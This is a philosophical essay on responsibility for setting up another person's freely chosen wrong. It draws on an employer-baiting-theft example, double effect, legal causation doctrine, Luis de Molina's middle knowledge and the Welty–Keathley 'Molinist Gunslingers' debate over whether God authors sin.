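# Responsibility for setting up a wrong that someone else freely commits

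## What it means to set up another's wrongdoing

People can be responsible for wrongs that others commit. Someone who pays for a killing is a clear example. The case is harder when nobody pays for, orders or requests the wrong. Instead, one person (the arranger) foresees that another (the wrongdoer) will do wrong in certain circumstances and helps to bring those circumstances about, and the wrongdoer then freely chooses to do it. Theologians, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much blame, if any, the arranger deserves, partly because "setting up" covers several different things.

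An employer leaves £200 on a desk at closing time, expecting one particular employee, who will be alone in the office that evening, to take it. He does. Anyone would call him a thief, but it is less clear how to judge her.

Germany's Federal Labour Court heard a similar case. According to a short notice in the German trade journal SBZ, a company secretly put extra change into a saleswoman's till to see whether she would hand over the surplus, and dismissed her when she did not record it. The court held that employers may secretly test their staff's honesty without the works council's consent, provided they use no technical devices. The saleswoman still won, because the company could not prove that it had added the money. The court did not need to decide whether an employer who expects the theft shares the blame for it.

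### Permitting, enabling, tempting, procuring

Keep the desk, the money and the theft as they are, and change only what the employer does.

Suppose a customer left the money behind. The employer sees it on her way out, guesses that it will be stolen and goes home. She *permits* the theft, since she could have prevented it and did not. If she puts the money there herself, she *enables* the theft, because she supplies something that the thief needs.

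*Tempting* involves the employee's state of mind. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2022), in *Entrapment, temptation and virtue testing*, describe a tempted person as one who feels an urge to do something and is conflicted about it. To tempt him intentionally is to give him the opportunity and intend that he feel the urge. The employer does this if she knows that he is behind with his rent and fans the notes out where he will see them, wanting him to feel the urge to take them.

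*Procuring* requires communication. On the same account, one person procures another's act by working on his will through a request, a recommendation, a bribe, a threat or even a heavy hint. Saying "Nobody ever counts that money" would probably qualify. Leaving a wallet in the street for someone to pick up would not, and neither would slipping him a drug that makes him act, because a drug does not appeal to his will.

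Leaving money on a desk may involve no temptation. Hill and colleagues imagine a person who is sure that a colleague, Kim, is honest, and who leaves money lying about to prove it to a doubter. This gives Kim an opportunity to steal, but the person wants and expects her to leave the money alone. Hill and colleagues call this virtue testing, though an onlooker could not tell it from a trap.

Hill and colleagues argue that it matters whether the employer spoke, because a person who asks for a wrong allies herself with it, much as a liar stands behind a falsehood more fully than someone who merely misleads. Their evidence is that the employee's protest "You told me to" has some force afterwards, while "You tempted me" has much less. They hold that procuring a wrong is therefore worse than tempting someone into it, other things being equal, even when the request fails. But a well-judged temptation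 can do far more to bring about a theft than a half-hearted suggestion, and their argument does not settle which of those is worse.

### Foresight and intention

Foresight means expecting, with any degree of probability up to certainty, that the wrong will happen. Anyone who trusts another person knows that he might betray the trust, and there is nothing wrong with trusting him anyway. It is also possible to be more confident that someone in a group will do wrong than that any particular member will. A firm that leaves cash on a thousand desks can be nearly sure that someone will take some, while thinking each employee unlikely to.

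Intention means aiming at the wrong, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A rough test is whether the arranger's plan would have failed if the wrong had not happened. If the employer wants to catch her employee stealing, she needs him to steal. If she left the money out because the safe had jammed and she had a train to catch, she would be glad to find it still there in the morning.

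Intending another's wrong and foreseeing it can each occur largely without the other. Hill and colleagues describe a Mafia boss who steers an impressionable recruit towards killing a rival. The boss's predictions of how the recruit will react may be little better than guesses, but he still seems at fault because he intends the killing.

Catholic moral theologians worked out this distinction for scandal, their term for something said or done, evil in itself or in appearance, that leads someone else into sin. Catholic Answers' *Scandal* explains that scandal is direct when the person intends the other's sin and indirect when she does not intend it but gives the occasion for it. Foreseeing the other's sin does not always make the act wrong. A judge may demand an oath from a witness who will probably perjure himself, and a person in need may borrow from a usurer who will charge unjust interest,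 provided there is a serious reason and the other could do what is asked without sin.

The more general principle is the doctrine of double effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces to Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence. Under the traditional version a person may do something that she knows will have a bad effect if four conditions hold:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
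2. She intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not her means of reaching the good one.
4. The good is weighty enough to justify allowing the bad.

The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while the other attacks a military target and foresees the same number of civilian deaths. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect condemn the first pilot and may acquit the second, because only the first uses the deaths as a means.

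In the desk case, the doctrine counts against the employer who wants to catch a thief, because the theft is her means of doing so. The employer with the jammed safe meets the second and third conditions, but that does not clear her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling a harm a side effect never justifies it by itself; the reason must also be proportionate, and the person must look for less harmful ways of getting what she wants. This employer had a less harmful option, since she could have put the notes in her handbag.

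The distinction between means and side effect is hard to apply for two reasons. First, the employer who sets a trap might claim to intend only that the man pick up the notes in front of a camera, and to foresee that this would be stealing. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution. Second, Joshua Knobe's experiments found that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who already disapproves of the trap may therefore judge that the employer intended the theft, and then cite that intention as grounds for disapproving.

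It is also unclear whether intending another's wrong is always forbidden. Hill and colleagues base a counterexample on the attempt to shoot Queen Victoria in May 1842. John Francis had already pointed a pistol at her once and escaped. Imagine that Prince Albert sees him load it again and waits to raise the alarm until Francis takes aim, so that the guards catch him in the act. Albert intends that Francis do something wrong, yet he seems to do nothing wrong himself, though the delay might endanger the Queen. Hill and colleagues infer that two features chiefly make such conduct bad: the arranger believes that the target would not otherwise have gone on to do anything as bad, or the arranger does not intend the episode to prevent later wrongs. Strong enough reasons can outweigh even these features.

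### Cause, blame and liability

The word "responsible" covers several relations that can exist separately. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it. Courts usually test for this by asking whether the outcome would have happened without what the defendant did. Without the employer's £200, there would have been no theft that evening. Moral blame requires more than causal responsibility. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flicks a light switch that someone has secretly rigged to a bomb. She causes the explosion, but she could not reasonably have known that she would.

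Legal liability, by contrast, is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay. The encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law* notes that it can exist without any causal contribution, since an employer may be liable for an employee's torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) without having helped to cause them.

Each person's blame depends on what that person knew, did and wanted, so the employer's blame does not reduce the employee's. Compensation is different because the total is fixed. If the employee took £200, repayments to the owner should total £200, whoever makes them. Lawyers show the limits of the but-for test with a case in which two hunters independently shoot a third through the heart at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. If both men meant to kill, neither is less of a murderer because the other also fired.

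An arranger can still reduce the wrongdoer's blame by changing his situation. If the employer threatens the man into stealing, the man's fear makes him less blameworthy, but it would do so equally if it had come from somewhere else. The philosopher Paul Hughes has argued that temptation alone has a similar effect, since it creates a conflict in a person's will and so compromises the autonomy that culpability requires. Hill and colleagues reply that tempting is not compelling, and that a person whose autonomy is only partly diminished is still partly culpable. Their reply seems right about £200 left on a desk, since most people could walk past it.

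The employee may still have a grievance. Tadros (2020), in *Distributing responsibility*, argues that choices affecting what other people will be responsible for can be fair or unfair. An employer who baits one man's desk gives him, but not his colleagues, the chance to become a thief. He can object to being singled out without denying that he stole.

In one influential legal theory, a later actor replaces the earlier one as the responsible party if he is old enough, of sound mind, fully informed and not pressured by what the earlier one did. The English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams held this view, drawing on H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Lawyers call the later actor's choice an intervening free act. The House of Lords endorsed the principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, which concerned a drug user who injected himself and died. On this theory the employer did not cause the theft, and she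 can be criminally liable only under the separate rules of complicity, which cover people who aid, encourage or procure an offence.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) argues that the courts do not apply the theory consistently. When a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots at him and kills the hostage, the gunman is still criminally responsible for the death, even though the officer fired voluntarily and the police may be liable for negligence. The article also argues that it is odd to treat an addict craving his next dose as a model of free choice. Williams, however, accepted that causes shape human behaviour. He offered a rule for assigning responsibility in court, so an employer whom the rule excuses may still have behaved badly.

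### Five questions for any arranger

These distinctions turn on facts that five questions bring out.

1. **What did the arranger know?** How probable was the wrong, and did the arranger expect it of a particular person or only of someone in a crowd?
2. **What did the arranger contribute?** Permitting, enabling, tempting and procuring are the main possibilities, and one arranger may do several.
3. **What did the arranger aim at?** The wrong may have been the goal, a means, a side effect, or something the arranger hoped would not happen.
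4. **Had the arranger a duty to prevent the wrong?** Such a duty may run to the victim, to the wrongdoer or to both.
5. **How free was the wrongdoer?** Age, understanding, pressure and compulsion all bear on this.

In the case of the cash on the desk, the employer expected this particular employee to steal it, though she could not be certain. She provided the money and the opportunity, but she did not ask him to steal or hint that he should. The employee acted as freely as thieves usually do, since he was an adult who knew whose money it was and nobody had pressured him. He is fully to blame for the theft, whatever we decide about her.

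Her duty depends partly on whose money it was. If it belonged to a customer, she owed the customer some care over it. If it was her own, only the employee could have had a claim on her, and the theologians thought he might have. Catholic Answers gives the rule that a person should forgo even a harmless act that would lead the weak into sin, if she can do so without great inconvenience, and locking a drawer is not a great inconvenience. The Catechism passage reproduced in Beliefnet's *Respect for the souls of others* is stricter with people in authority. It holds anyone who uses power in a way that leads others to do wrong responsible for the evil encouraged, including business leaders whose rules encourage fraud.

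The rest depends mostly on her aim. If money had been vanishing for months and she wanted to stop it, she has a respectable defence. If the man had never stolen and she was looking for an excuse to dismiss him, she did him a serious wrong, though not the same wrong as his. Theologians disputed whether someone who gives occasion for a theft without intending it offends only against charity or also against justice, but according to Catholic Answers none of them required her to make restitution as the thief must.

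Theologians faced the problem because they held that God knows what people will do and creates the world in which they do it. The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina tried to resolve it. Courts faced it when they tried people who had helped others commit crimes, and when defendants pleaded entrapment, claiming that officers had drawn them into a crime in order to prosecute them for it. Builders of predictive systems face it when their software can estimate how often people will break the law under conditions the company sets, such as a courier's delivery deadline.

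## Luis de Molina: a God who knows who will misuse the sword

Luis de Molina (1535–1600) was a Spanish Jesuit theologian who believed both that people choose freely and that God plans everything that happens. He tried to reconcile the two in a long book now known as the *Concordia*, published in Lisbon in 1588. According to the encyclopedia entry *Molina, Luis de (1535–1600)*, he and his Catholic opponents agreed that God intends or knowingly permits everything that takes place, and that he arranges created causes down to the last detail. They disagreed about how God can do this and still leave people free.

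A God of this kind knows everyone who will do wrong, puts them in the circumstances where they will do it and gives them the power to act. Christians nevertheless hold that he bears no guilt. Molina therefore had to explain how God differs from someone who hands a sword to a murderer, and he thought some of the usual explanations failed.

### Judas and the four stages of providence

Judas Iscariot, one of Jesus's twelve disciples, betrayed him to the priests for thirty pieces of silver. On Molina's account, God's plan for the betrayal has four stages, ordered by explanation rather than by time.

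1. By *natural knowledge* God knows everything that is necessary or possible. He knows that Judas could exist, that the priests could offer him money, and that he could then accept or refuse.
2. By *middle knowledge* God knows what every possible free creature would do in every possible circumstance. He knows that if Judas received the offer in exactly those circumstances, he would freely accept it.
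3. God *chooses a world*. He decides which creatures to make and which circumstances to put them in, and his choice includes Judas and the priests.
4. By *free knowledge* God knows what will actually happen, because he knows his own decision and what each creature would do under it. He now knows that Judas will betray Jesus.

The priests also act freely when they make their offer, so God needs middle knowledge about them too. To plan one betrayal, he has to know how each free choice in a long chain would go, given the circumstances that the earlier choices produced.

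Molina called this knowledge "middle" because it shares a feature with each of the other two kinds. Like natural knowledge, it comes before any decision God makes, so God does not choose what it contains. Like free knowledge, it is about things that could have been otherwise. Judas was able to refuse the money, and if it had been true that he would refuse it, God would have known that instead.

God therefore cannot create every possible world. There is a possible world in which Judas receives the same offer in the same circumstances and freely turns it down. God cannot create that world, because Judas would accept the offer in those circumstances. God can change the circumstances, not create Judas, or create him in those circumstances knowing that he will accept.

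The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who developed a similar theory in the 1970s, distinguished two ways of bringing something about. God *strongly actualizes* whatever he causes. He *weakly actualizes* an outcome when he causes circumstances in which a free agent will choose it, without causing the choice. Write C for the circumstances, including Judas's freedom, and B for the betrayal:

- God brings about C.
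- If C were the case, Judas would freely do B.
- Therefore B happens.

God makes the first premise true but only knows that the second is true. Critics ask what could make the second premise true before Judas exists, and Molina's defenders have not agreed on an answer. The question also matters for blame, because Molina can trace the betrayal to Judas and not to God only if the second premise is in some sense up to Judas.

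People often weakly actualize one another's choices. The employer who leaves £200 on a desk does this if the man takes the money. Unlike Molina's God, who cannot be wrong about what Judas would do, she might be wrong about what the man would do.

### God's part in the act itself

Most scholastic theologians, who worked in the tradition of the medieval universities, held that a creature cannot act without God's cooperation at that very moment, however complete its own powers are. They called this cooperation concurrence. On this view, God is still involved when Judas stands before the priests. Alfred Freddoso's *Suarez on God's Causal Involvement in Sinful Acts* places the doctrine between two others. Occasionalists believe that God alone produces every effect, so a fire never really heats the water above it. The opposite view is that God only keeps the fire in existence and the fire heats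 the water by itself. According to the doctrine of concurrence, God and the fire heat the water together, in a single act that belongs to both.

Freddoso's example is a letter written with a pen. The writer and the pen produce every stroke together, but the letter is black mainly because of the pen, and the word "philosophy" appears in it mainly because of the writer. If the word comes out faint because the pen is running dry, the defect comes from the pen alone, even though the writer helped produce the word.

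Molina applies the doctrine to sin in Disputation 32 of the *Concordia*, translated into English by Freddoso. His central claim is that God's concurrence is *indifferent*. God acts with the will, not on it, and his contribution could equally support a refusal or an acceptance. The will determines which kind of act results. God and Judas therefore produce the decision together, but Judas alone makes it a decision to betray, and a wicked one.

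Everyone agreed that God causes everything real in the act, including whatever makes it this act and not another. Molina's critics asked why God does not then also cause the fault that comes with it. Molina replied that God helps to produce the feature that makes the act a betrayal, but that God's influence is not the reason the act has that feature. He added that an act is faulty only in relation to a cause that departs from the rule it ought to follow, and that the only such cause here is Judas.

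Many of Molina's opponents were Dominicans. *Luis de Molina's Doctrine of Predestination and the Controversy with the Dominicans* (Rebalde, 2025) examines the criticisms that those at Salamanca published. The theory most often set against Molina's holds that God first moves the will towards a particular act and then cooperates in it. Francisco Suárez, a younger Jesuit whose views were close to Molina's, objected that if a will can want something evil only because God has moved it to do so, nobody can blame it for not having been moved the opposite way.

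Molina attacked a compromise version in *Disputation 27*, which he added after the first edition. One critic, Francisco Zumel, had claimed that God moves the will in this way to every act except sins. Molina answered that if people can sin without being moved in this way, they do not need it for their other acts either.

The Catholic Church had already ruled on part of the question. In 1547 the Council of Trent, which met in response to the Protestant Reformation, condemned anyone who taught that God does evil works as he does good ones, "not only permissively" but properly and of himself, so that Judas's betrayal was no less God's own work than the calling of Saint Paul (session 6, canon 6). Molina cites this canon in his *Concordia* (complete Spanish translation, *Concordia del libre arbitrio*, 2007) to prove that God does not cause sin, and then uses it against Catholics who thought that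 God moves the will to the sinful act itself.

The canon does not define "permit", so a man who sells a sword and a man who fails to take one from somebody's hand could both claim to have permitted a killing. Suárez's account is more exact. As Freddoso explains it, God permits a sinful act when he wills it only on condition that the person chooses it, also offers the person the power to do at least one contrary act, and does nothing to induce the sin.

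### The swordmaker

Before giving his own defence of God, Molina dismissed two others. Older theologians had argued that sin is only a lack, the failure of an act to match a rule, and that God cannot fail in this way because he is subject to no rule. Molina thought this explained too little, because God's goodness is a law to him, so he cannot lie, command a sin or incline anyone towards one. A defence of God must therefore explain why supplying the power for a sin does not offend against the same goodness.

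Domingo de Soto and Melchor Cano, two theologians of the Salamanca school, offered a different explanation. They argued that God supplies power to all creatures under a general law, almost as if he were a natural force, and that people do not blame natural forces for crimes. Molina replies that God freely made this law and freely grants his help each time. He adds that if applying a law only to the bad cases would be unjust, the law itself is unjust, because its fairness elsewhere does not make up for the injustice there. If he is right, a seller who would do wrong by supplying a known murderer cannot defend himself by saying that he supplies everyone on the same terms.

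Molina then compares God to a swordmaker. When people misuse a sword, we blame them and not its maker, because a sword is suited equally to good and bad uses. In the same way, he argues, we should attribute evil acts to those who abuse God's concurrence, and not to God.

Molina raises an objection to his own view. A swordmaker *is* at fault if he gives a sword to someone he knows will probably abuse it. God knows who will abuse his concurrence and could withhold it, so why is he not at fault too?

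Molina accepts the verdict on the swordmaker but replies that God's position is different, because God is lord of all and has a just reason for putting free creatures to the test. Those who choose well, with the help of grace, earn eternal life, and those who choose badly are justly punished. God is also not obliged to prevent sins, whereas human beings are, because the natural law of loving their neighbours requires them to prevent their neighbours' sins when they suitably can, and not to cooperate in them. Molina gives the example of a sailor, who is to blame for a shipwreck only if he was both able and obliged to prevent it, while God was able to prevent sins but not obliged to.

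Molina therefore has three defences: God's contribution is indifferent, he has no duty to prevent sin, and he has a just reason for the test.

Molina's own example shows that indifference cannot clear an arranger of responsibility without the other two. The sword is just as indifferent when the swordmaker knows that the buyer is likely to commit murder. Molina seems to see this, because he says that indifference proves only that God is not a positive cause of evil acts, and he deals separately with the complaint that God did not prevent them.

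If God has no duty to prevent sins, he cannot be blamed for failing to stop them. But the swordmaker's main fault is handing over the sword, which is different from failing to stop the killing. In Disputation 32, Molina says that human beings have a duty to prevent sins and a duty not to cooperate in them, but he concludes only that God lacks the first. He adds little about cooperation beyond saying that providence should not deny creatures what they need to act according to their natures. That may explain why God continues to support Judas's will once Judas is with the priests, but it does not explain why God put him there.

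It is also unclear why being lord of all would remove the duty. Human duties to neighbours come from a divine command, and nobody commands God, but Molina has already refused to excuse God on the ground that God is above all rules. Molina must therefore believe that God's goodness forbids him to prompt a sin but allows him to knowingly give someone the opportunity to sin. Many people would accept this distinction, but it is what the objector doubts.

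Molina's reply also does not mention the person whom the buyer kills with the sword. It deals only with God and the creature being tested. This omission is easy to miss in Judas's case, because Christians believe that Jesus accepted his death. Most murder victims have not accepted theirs, and a just reason for testing the murderer is not obviously a reason that his victim should have to respect.

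Molina's case depends mainly on the third defence, that God has a just reason for the test. The test is meant to give creatures the chance to earn a reward by their own choices, not to inform God, who already knows the result. Those who pass still earn their reward, even though God foreknew that they would.

The defence is weaker for those who fail. God cannot put Judas to the test in the hope that he will pass. Molina could reply that Judas still had a real opportunity. In his next disputation he says that God gives us free will, and supports it, so that we may do good, and that God often gives special help towards good acts but never towards bad ones. Suárez similarly argued that the power God offers for acts nobody performs is not wasted, because without it the acts people do perform would not be free. These replies support the claim that Judas chose freely, but they do not show that he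 was better off for having the choice.

Perhaps the betrayal left other people better off, since Christians believe that the death it led to saved humanity. But if God included the betrayal for that reason, it seems to be a means to his end, and the doctrine of double effect forbids using a wrong as a means. Molina insists that God does not intend sin. He could add that God wanted Jesus's death but did not need a traitor, since the authorities might have arrested Jesus without one. But the execution was also an injustice that somebody had to commit, so it raises the same problem. The traditional answer is that God willed Jesus's acceptance of death and merely permitted what his killers did. As with the employer with the camera, this raises the problem of closeness, because it is unclear whether the distinction is real or only a convenient description.

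### Choosing the circumstances

Besides concurring in human acts, God chooses which world to create, and Molina's claim of indifference does not cover that choice. Suppose God can either let Judas meet the priests or have him fall ill in Galilee that week. God's concurrence would be equally indifferent in both cases. But he knows that Judas would betray Jesus in the first case and not in the second, so choosing between them settles whether the betrayal happens. Similarly, the steel in a sword can be put to good or bad use, but if a swordmaker knows how each customer would use the sword, his choice of whom to serve is not indifferent.

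In *Disputation 27*, Molina argues that the same consent to sex would be sinful with a woman to whom the man is not married and good with his wife, so the circumstances alone make the moral difference. His aim was to show that the will needs no extra push from God to act well. But if God arranges the circumstances, he helps to settle whether an act is wrong as well as whether it happens.

A defender of Molina can say that the person knows these circumstances too and could respond to them differently. Nothing about meeting the priests compels Judas, and God did not decide that Judas would accept their money if they offered it. This shows that God does not cause the choice, but it does not settle whether God may select the one setting in which he knows the person will choose badly.

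Suárez's idea that God wills a sinful act only on condition that the person chooses it does not settle the question either. Against the Dominicans, he argued that anyone who absolutely wills a particular act, with this object and in these circumstances, also wills the badness that belongs to it. His own account avoids this result because God does not will the act absolutely. But a God with middle knowledge knows, before he decides anything, that the condition will be met. Freddoso points out that on this account it is ultimately up to God whether people enter the circumstances in which he foresees their acts. He counts this in Suárez's favour, because it keeps even sinful acts under God's control. The contemporary philosopher Greg Welty argues that Molinism has no advantage here over Calvinism, which holds that God determines every human choice, and that if either view makes God the author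 of sin, both do.

Indifference therefore describes what God causes, but not what he chooses. To defend the choice, Molina has to say that God foresees the sin without intending it and has a good enough reason to go ahead. A human who set up a wrong might say the same, but any certainty she had about the outcome would count against her. For Suárez, God's certainty is part of the defence. If God did not know what people would do, he would not know which sins he was permitting, so he could not permit particular sins as part of a plan.

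### The rule for human arrangers

Molina did not think that people could defend themselves in the way that God can be defended. According to the New Testament letter of James (1:13), nobody who is tempted should say that God is tempting them, because he tempts nobody. Molina takes this to mean that God tempts nobody *to evil*, which leaves room for the tests that Molina thinks God sets. He also cites Fulgentius of Ruspe, a sixth-century bishop, who held that God is not the author of what he punishes. Molina asks who but a cruel person would punish someone else for something that he himself was responsible for. That question is awkward for a person who sets a trap in order to punish whoever falls into it.

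Thomas Aquinas, whose authority both Molina and the Dominicans recognised, worked out the rule for human beings more fully. In the *Summa Theologiae* he says that scandal gives another person only an "occasion" of ruin, because other people's conduct can contribute to a person's sin but only his own will can be its sufficient cause. Giving the occasion may still be a sin, even if the giver does not intend the other to fall, when the act by its nature tends to lead people into sin, as public sin does. If someone does a good act and an ill-disposed neighbour responds with envy, only the neighbour is at fault.

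Elsewhere in the *Summa* Aquinas asks whether a person may borrow money at interest when the lender sins by charging it. He answers that we may never induce anyone to sin, but may use another's sin for a good purpose, as God does. Someone in need may borrow from a man who already lends at interest as a business, but may not persuade a reluctant man to start. The borrower asks only for the loan, which the lender could make without charge. Aquinas adds that a traveller who falls among thieves may show them his property to save his life, although they sin by taking it.

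In both examples, the person who makes use of another's sin also bears the harm. The borrower owes the interest, and the traveller loses his goods. But when a swordmaker sells to a likely murderer, he is paid and somebody else is killed. Aquinas's reasoning does not obviously extend to that sale, even if the customer is as ready to sin as any moneylender. Courts have since faced a related question about arms makers who know that some of their guns will reach criminals.

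Later casuists, moral theologians who reasoned from particular cases, discussed a case very close to the money on the desk. In the eighteenth century, Alphonsus Liguori allowed a father or master who suspected a son or servant of stealing to leave the opportunity in place, to catch him and correct him. The father or master would be permitting one theft to prevent many. Whether he might set up the opportunity himself was more doubtful, and Liguori reported that moralists disagreed. Those who allowed it said that he supplied only the material for a sin, which the thief was free to leave alone.

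That is the indifference defence applied to a purse, and the swordmaker case shows that it is not enough. Whoever leaves the money out also needs a good reason and some authority to test the other person. Fathers and masters could claim a limited authority to test members of their households in order to correct them. An employer who leaves money on a desk as bait because she wants an excuse to dismiss someone cannot claim that purpose.

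## Greg Welty's living bullet: does free will clear the one who fires?

Molina's modern followers often object that Calvinism, the branch of Protestantism that descends from John Calvin, makes God the author of sin because it says he determines every human choice. They think their own view avoids this problem because it holds that Judas could have refused the priests' money. In *How Biblical is Molinism? (Part 4)*, published by SharperIron, the Calvinist philosopher James Anderson quotes a blunt version of the objection from the American Molinist William Lane Craig. If God moved Judas to betray Jesus, Craig writes, Calvinists seem in effect "to turn God into the Devil".

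Calvinists deny that God is the author of sin. In the 1640s an assembly of English and Scottish ministers drew up the Westminster Confession of Faith, the best-known statement of Calvinist belief in English. The Confession states that God freely ordains "whatsoever comes to pass", "yet so, as thereby neither is God the author of sin", and that he does no violence to the wills of his creatures. A later chapter adds that the sinfulness of an act comes "only from the creature, and not from God". The Confession does not explain how God can ordain a sin without being its author.

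Greg Welty, a Calvinist who teaches philosophy at Southeastern Baptist Theological Seminary in North Carolina, thinks Calvinists can leave this a mystery, but his main argument, in "Molinist Gunslingers", does not rely on that. He grants the Molinists their worst description of Calvinism, on which God is the sufficient cause of every sin, and argues that Molinists are then in the same position. He first read the paper at a conference in 2010 and published it in 2016 (Welty 2025, *Welty CV*).

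The Gospel Coalition's *Calvinism and the Problem of Evil*, a review of the book that contains Welty's chapter, lists three answers that Calvinists usually give. They deny that God causes or intends sin, say that causing it would be consistent with his goodness, or reply that rival views have the same problem. Welty gives the third answer. A reviewer for Credo Magazine pointed out that it cannot show that God is innocent. But if this answer works, it shows that someone who sets up a wrong needs some defence besides the wrongdoer's freedom.

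### The two guns

The philosopher Tyler McNabb sets out Welty's reasoning in three steps. As McNabb (2018), in *Super Mario Strikes Back*, presents it:

1. If God's way of bringing things about under Molinism is close enough to sufficient causation, Molinists inherit every difficulty that Calvinists have about God's authorship of sin, his responsibility and his blame.
2. It is close enough.
3. Molinists therefore inherit those difficulties.

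A sufficient cause guarantees its effect. Putting Judas in front of the priests does not guarantee the betrayal in this sense, because Judas is free to walk away. The argument therefore depends on step 2, which Welty supports with two stories about guns.

In the first, a man takes an ordinary gun, aims at an innocent person and pulls the trigger. He is obviously responsible for the death. Yet to kill by pulling a trigger, he also relies on the laws of nature, which he did not choose and could have been different.

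In the second story the gun fires Bullet Bill, the black bullet with an evil grin in Nintendo's Mario games. Welty supposes that each Bullet Bill is a person with free will in the strong sense that Molinists require, so that nothing determines what he chooses. Pulling the trigger creates him and fires him. The shooter knows in advance that the first Bullet Bill would freely kill Angie if fired, the second would kill Beth, and the third would kill Caroline. He fires three times, and all three women die.

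Each bullet is guilty of murder, since he could have swerved. Welty thinks the shooter is just as guilty as the man with the ordinary gun. He finds it implausible that the shooter is less responsible "simply because he didn't directly cause Bullet Bill to do what he did".

Molinists might defend the shooter in the second story by saying that his act was not enough to cause the deaths, and that he merely relied on facts about the bullets that were not up to him and could have been otherwise. The first story removes this defence, because the man with the ordinary gun could say the same about the laws of nature. Molina relied on these two features of middle knowledge when he argued that God is not the cause of what people freely do.

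Welty concludes that Molinists have worked hard to show that the human sinner remains responsible, but have paid too little attention to whether God is responsible as well. Showing that the sinner is responsible does not settle whether God is, since one person's blame does not reduce another's.

In *Calvinism and the Problem of Evil*, another review of the same book, Turner (2018) objects to step 2. Turner argues that God only weakly actualizes a free choice, so his responsibility for it is indirect and weak, whereas he would have a different kind of responsibility for a choice he determined. Turner is right that weakly actualizing a choice differs from determining it. Similarly, in Hart and Honoré's legal theory, Bullet Bill's free choice would break the causal chain between the shooter and Angie's death, so a court would have to treat the shooter as an accomplice.

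But the shooter, too, only weakly actualizes the killings. If indirect responsibility is always weak, he is much less guilty than the man with the ordinary gun, and few people will believe that. Someone who pays for a killing is only indirectly responsible for it, yet is usually as guilty as the killer. Turner needs to explain why God's indirect responsibility is weaker than the shooter's.

### Eight meanings of "author of sin"

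Anderson defends a similar conclusion by asking what the charge means. He writes of Augustinians, a wider group that includes Calvinists, and looks for a sense of "author of sin" that condemns their view and spares Molinism. He considers eight:

| God is the author of sin if he... | Anderson's reply |
|---|---|
| 1. decrees that creatures will sin | Both sides believe this. |
| 2. scripts sin, as a novelist scripts a story | Both sides believe this too. |
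| 3. acts so as to ensure that creatures sin | Both believe it. For Molinists, God does so by choosing which world to create. |
| 4. determines that creatures sin | Only Calvinists believe this, but the charge merely restates their view. |
| 5. causally determines that they sin | Calvinists need not believe it, and if they do, the charge again restates their view. |
| 6. creates or originates sin | Creating a person who sins is not creating a sin, and both sides deny that God was the first sinner. |
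| 7. intends that creatures sin | Both say that God deliberately ordains sin for the sake of some greater good, and both deny that he approves of it as an end. |
| 8. directly causes creatures to sin | Calvinists need not believe it, and no biblical text plainly rules it out. |

Anderson says the charge succeeds only if "author of sin" has a sense in which Calvinists are committed to God's being the author of sin, while Molinists and the Bible deny that he is. He finds no sense that meets all three conditions.

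The third condition is narrow because Anderson is asking which view the Bible supports and sets aside any moral principle that it does not clearly teach. Senses 4 and 5 separate the two views, and many people would think it worse to determine that someone does wrong than to put him in a situation where he will choose to. Anderson replies that this depends on disputed theories about free will. That may be a fair reply in an argument about scripture, but it does not show whether the two acts are morally alike.

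His list is still useful for judging human arrangers. The employer who leaves out £200 cannot do anything in senses 4, 5 or 8, because she has no power to determine another person's choice. She can do something close to sense 3, though she cannot make the theft certain. If she wanted the theft, sense 7 is the hardest for her to escape.

Anderson's reading of the letter of James suggests the same conclusion. He takes tempting to mean putting something in front of a person, or putting the person in a situation, *in the hope* that they will sin.

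### What the shooter wants

Kenneth Keathley, Welty's seminary colleague and friend, has given the fullest Molinist reply. In *Molinist Gunslingers Redux*, Keathley (2018) agrees that Molinists have no moral advantage over Calvinists who decline to explain how God ordains sin, but he objects to those who explain it by causal determinism. He also warns that Welty's argument might prove too much, since it would apply to any theology in which God knows everything in advance.

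Keathley agrees with Welty that both shooters are murderers, and he accepts that a man who hires a killer is guilty of the killer's crime. But he thinks that God, unlike the shooters, does not intend a death. In his view, God knows that Bullet Bill will freely commit the murder but does not create him merely so that he will commit it.

Keathley's second point, about where the evil intention begins, compares God with the police. In a lawful sting, the suspect already means to commit the crime and officers give him the chance, whereas in entrapment they put the intention into his mind. Molinists hold that the intention begins in the sinner. Keathley argues that on causal determinism God ultimately puts it there, which makes God like the officers who entrap.

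Two analogies support the point about aims. The first is the German bombing of Coventry in 1940. On one account, which many historians reject, Winston Churchill knew from decoded messages that the raid was coming but gave the city no special protection, so that the Germans would not learn that Britain could read their codes. Even if that were true, Keathley says, Churchill would not share the bombers' guilt. In the second, an executioner puts a condemned criminal to death and secretly enjoys killing. His enjoyment is wicked, but it does not make the state's purpose unjust.

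In the living gun example, Bullet Bill's intention to kill begins in Bullet Bill, and the shooter neither planted it nor could have changed it. Keathley still finds the shooter guilty, so the fact that an intention began in someone else cannot be enough to clear the person who set up the wrong. His defence of God must rest on his other point, about what God aims at.

Suppose the shooter does not want anyone to die. Wolves are attacking a village, and only the noise of his gun will drive them off. He knows that a bullet from the ordinary gun will ricochet and kill Angie, and that a bullet from the living gun will freely turn and kill her. Her death is a side effect in both cases, and he has the same defence, that firing was the only way to save the village. He is equally sure in both cases that Angie will die, and she has as much reason to object, even if some people will feel that he needs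 a slightly weaker reason to fire when the bullet freely chooses to kill her.

So a defence based on aims, if it works at all, seems to work with either gun, and a Calvinist could use it too. Keathley himself quotes the Calvinist Paul Helm, who holds that God ordains evil but does not intend it "as evil", because God has other aims.

Where the intention came from matters more to Bullet Bill. If the shooter had built him so that he had to kill, Bill could complain that the shooter had made him a murderer, and it would be monstrous for the shooter to punish him. Vicens (2012) similarly argues in *Divine Determinism* that a God who determines everything would be causally and morally responsible for the evil people do, and would commit a great injustice by condemning them for it. The objection is weaker against a God who only knew what they would freely choose. Free will therefore affects what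 the arranger owes the wrongdoer much more than what he owes the victim.

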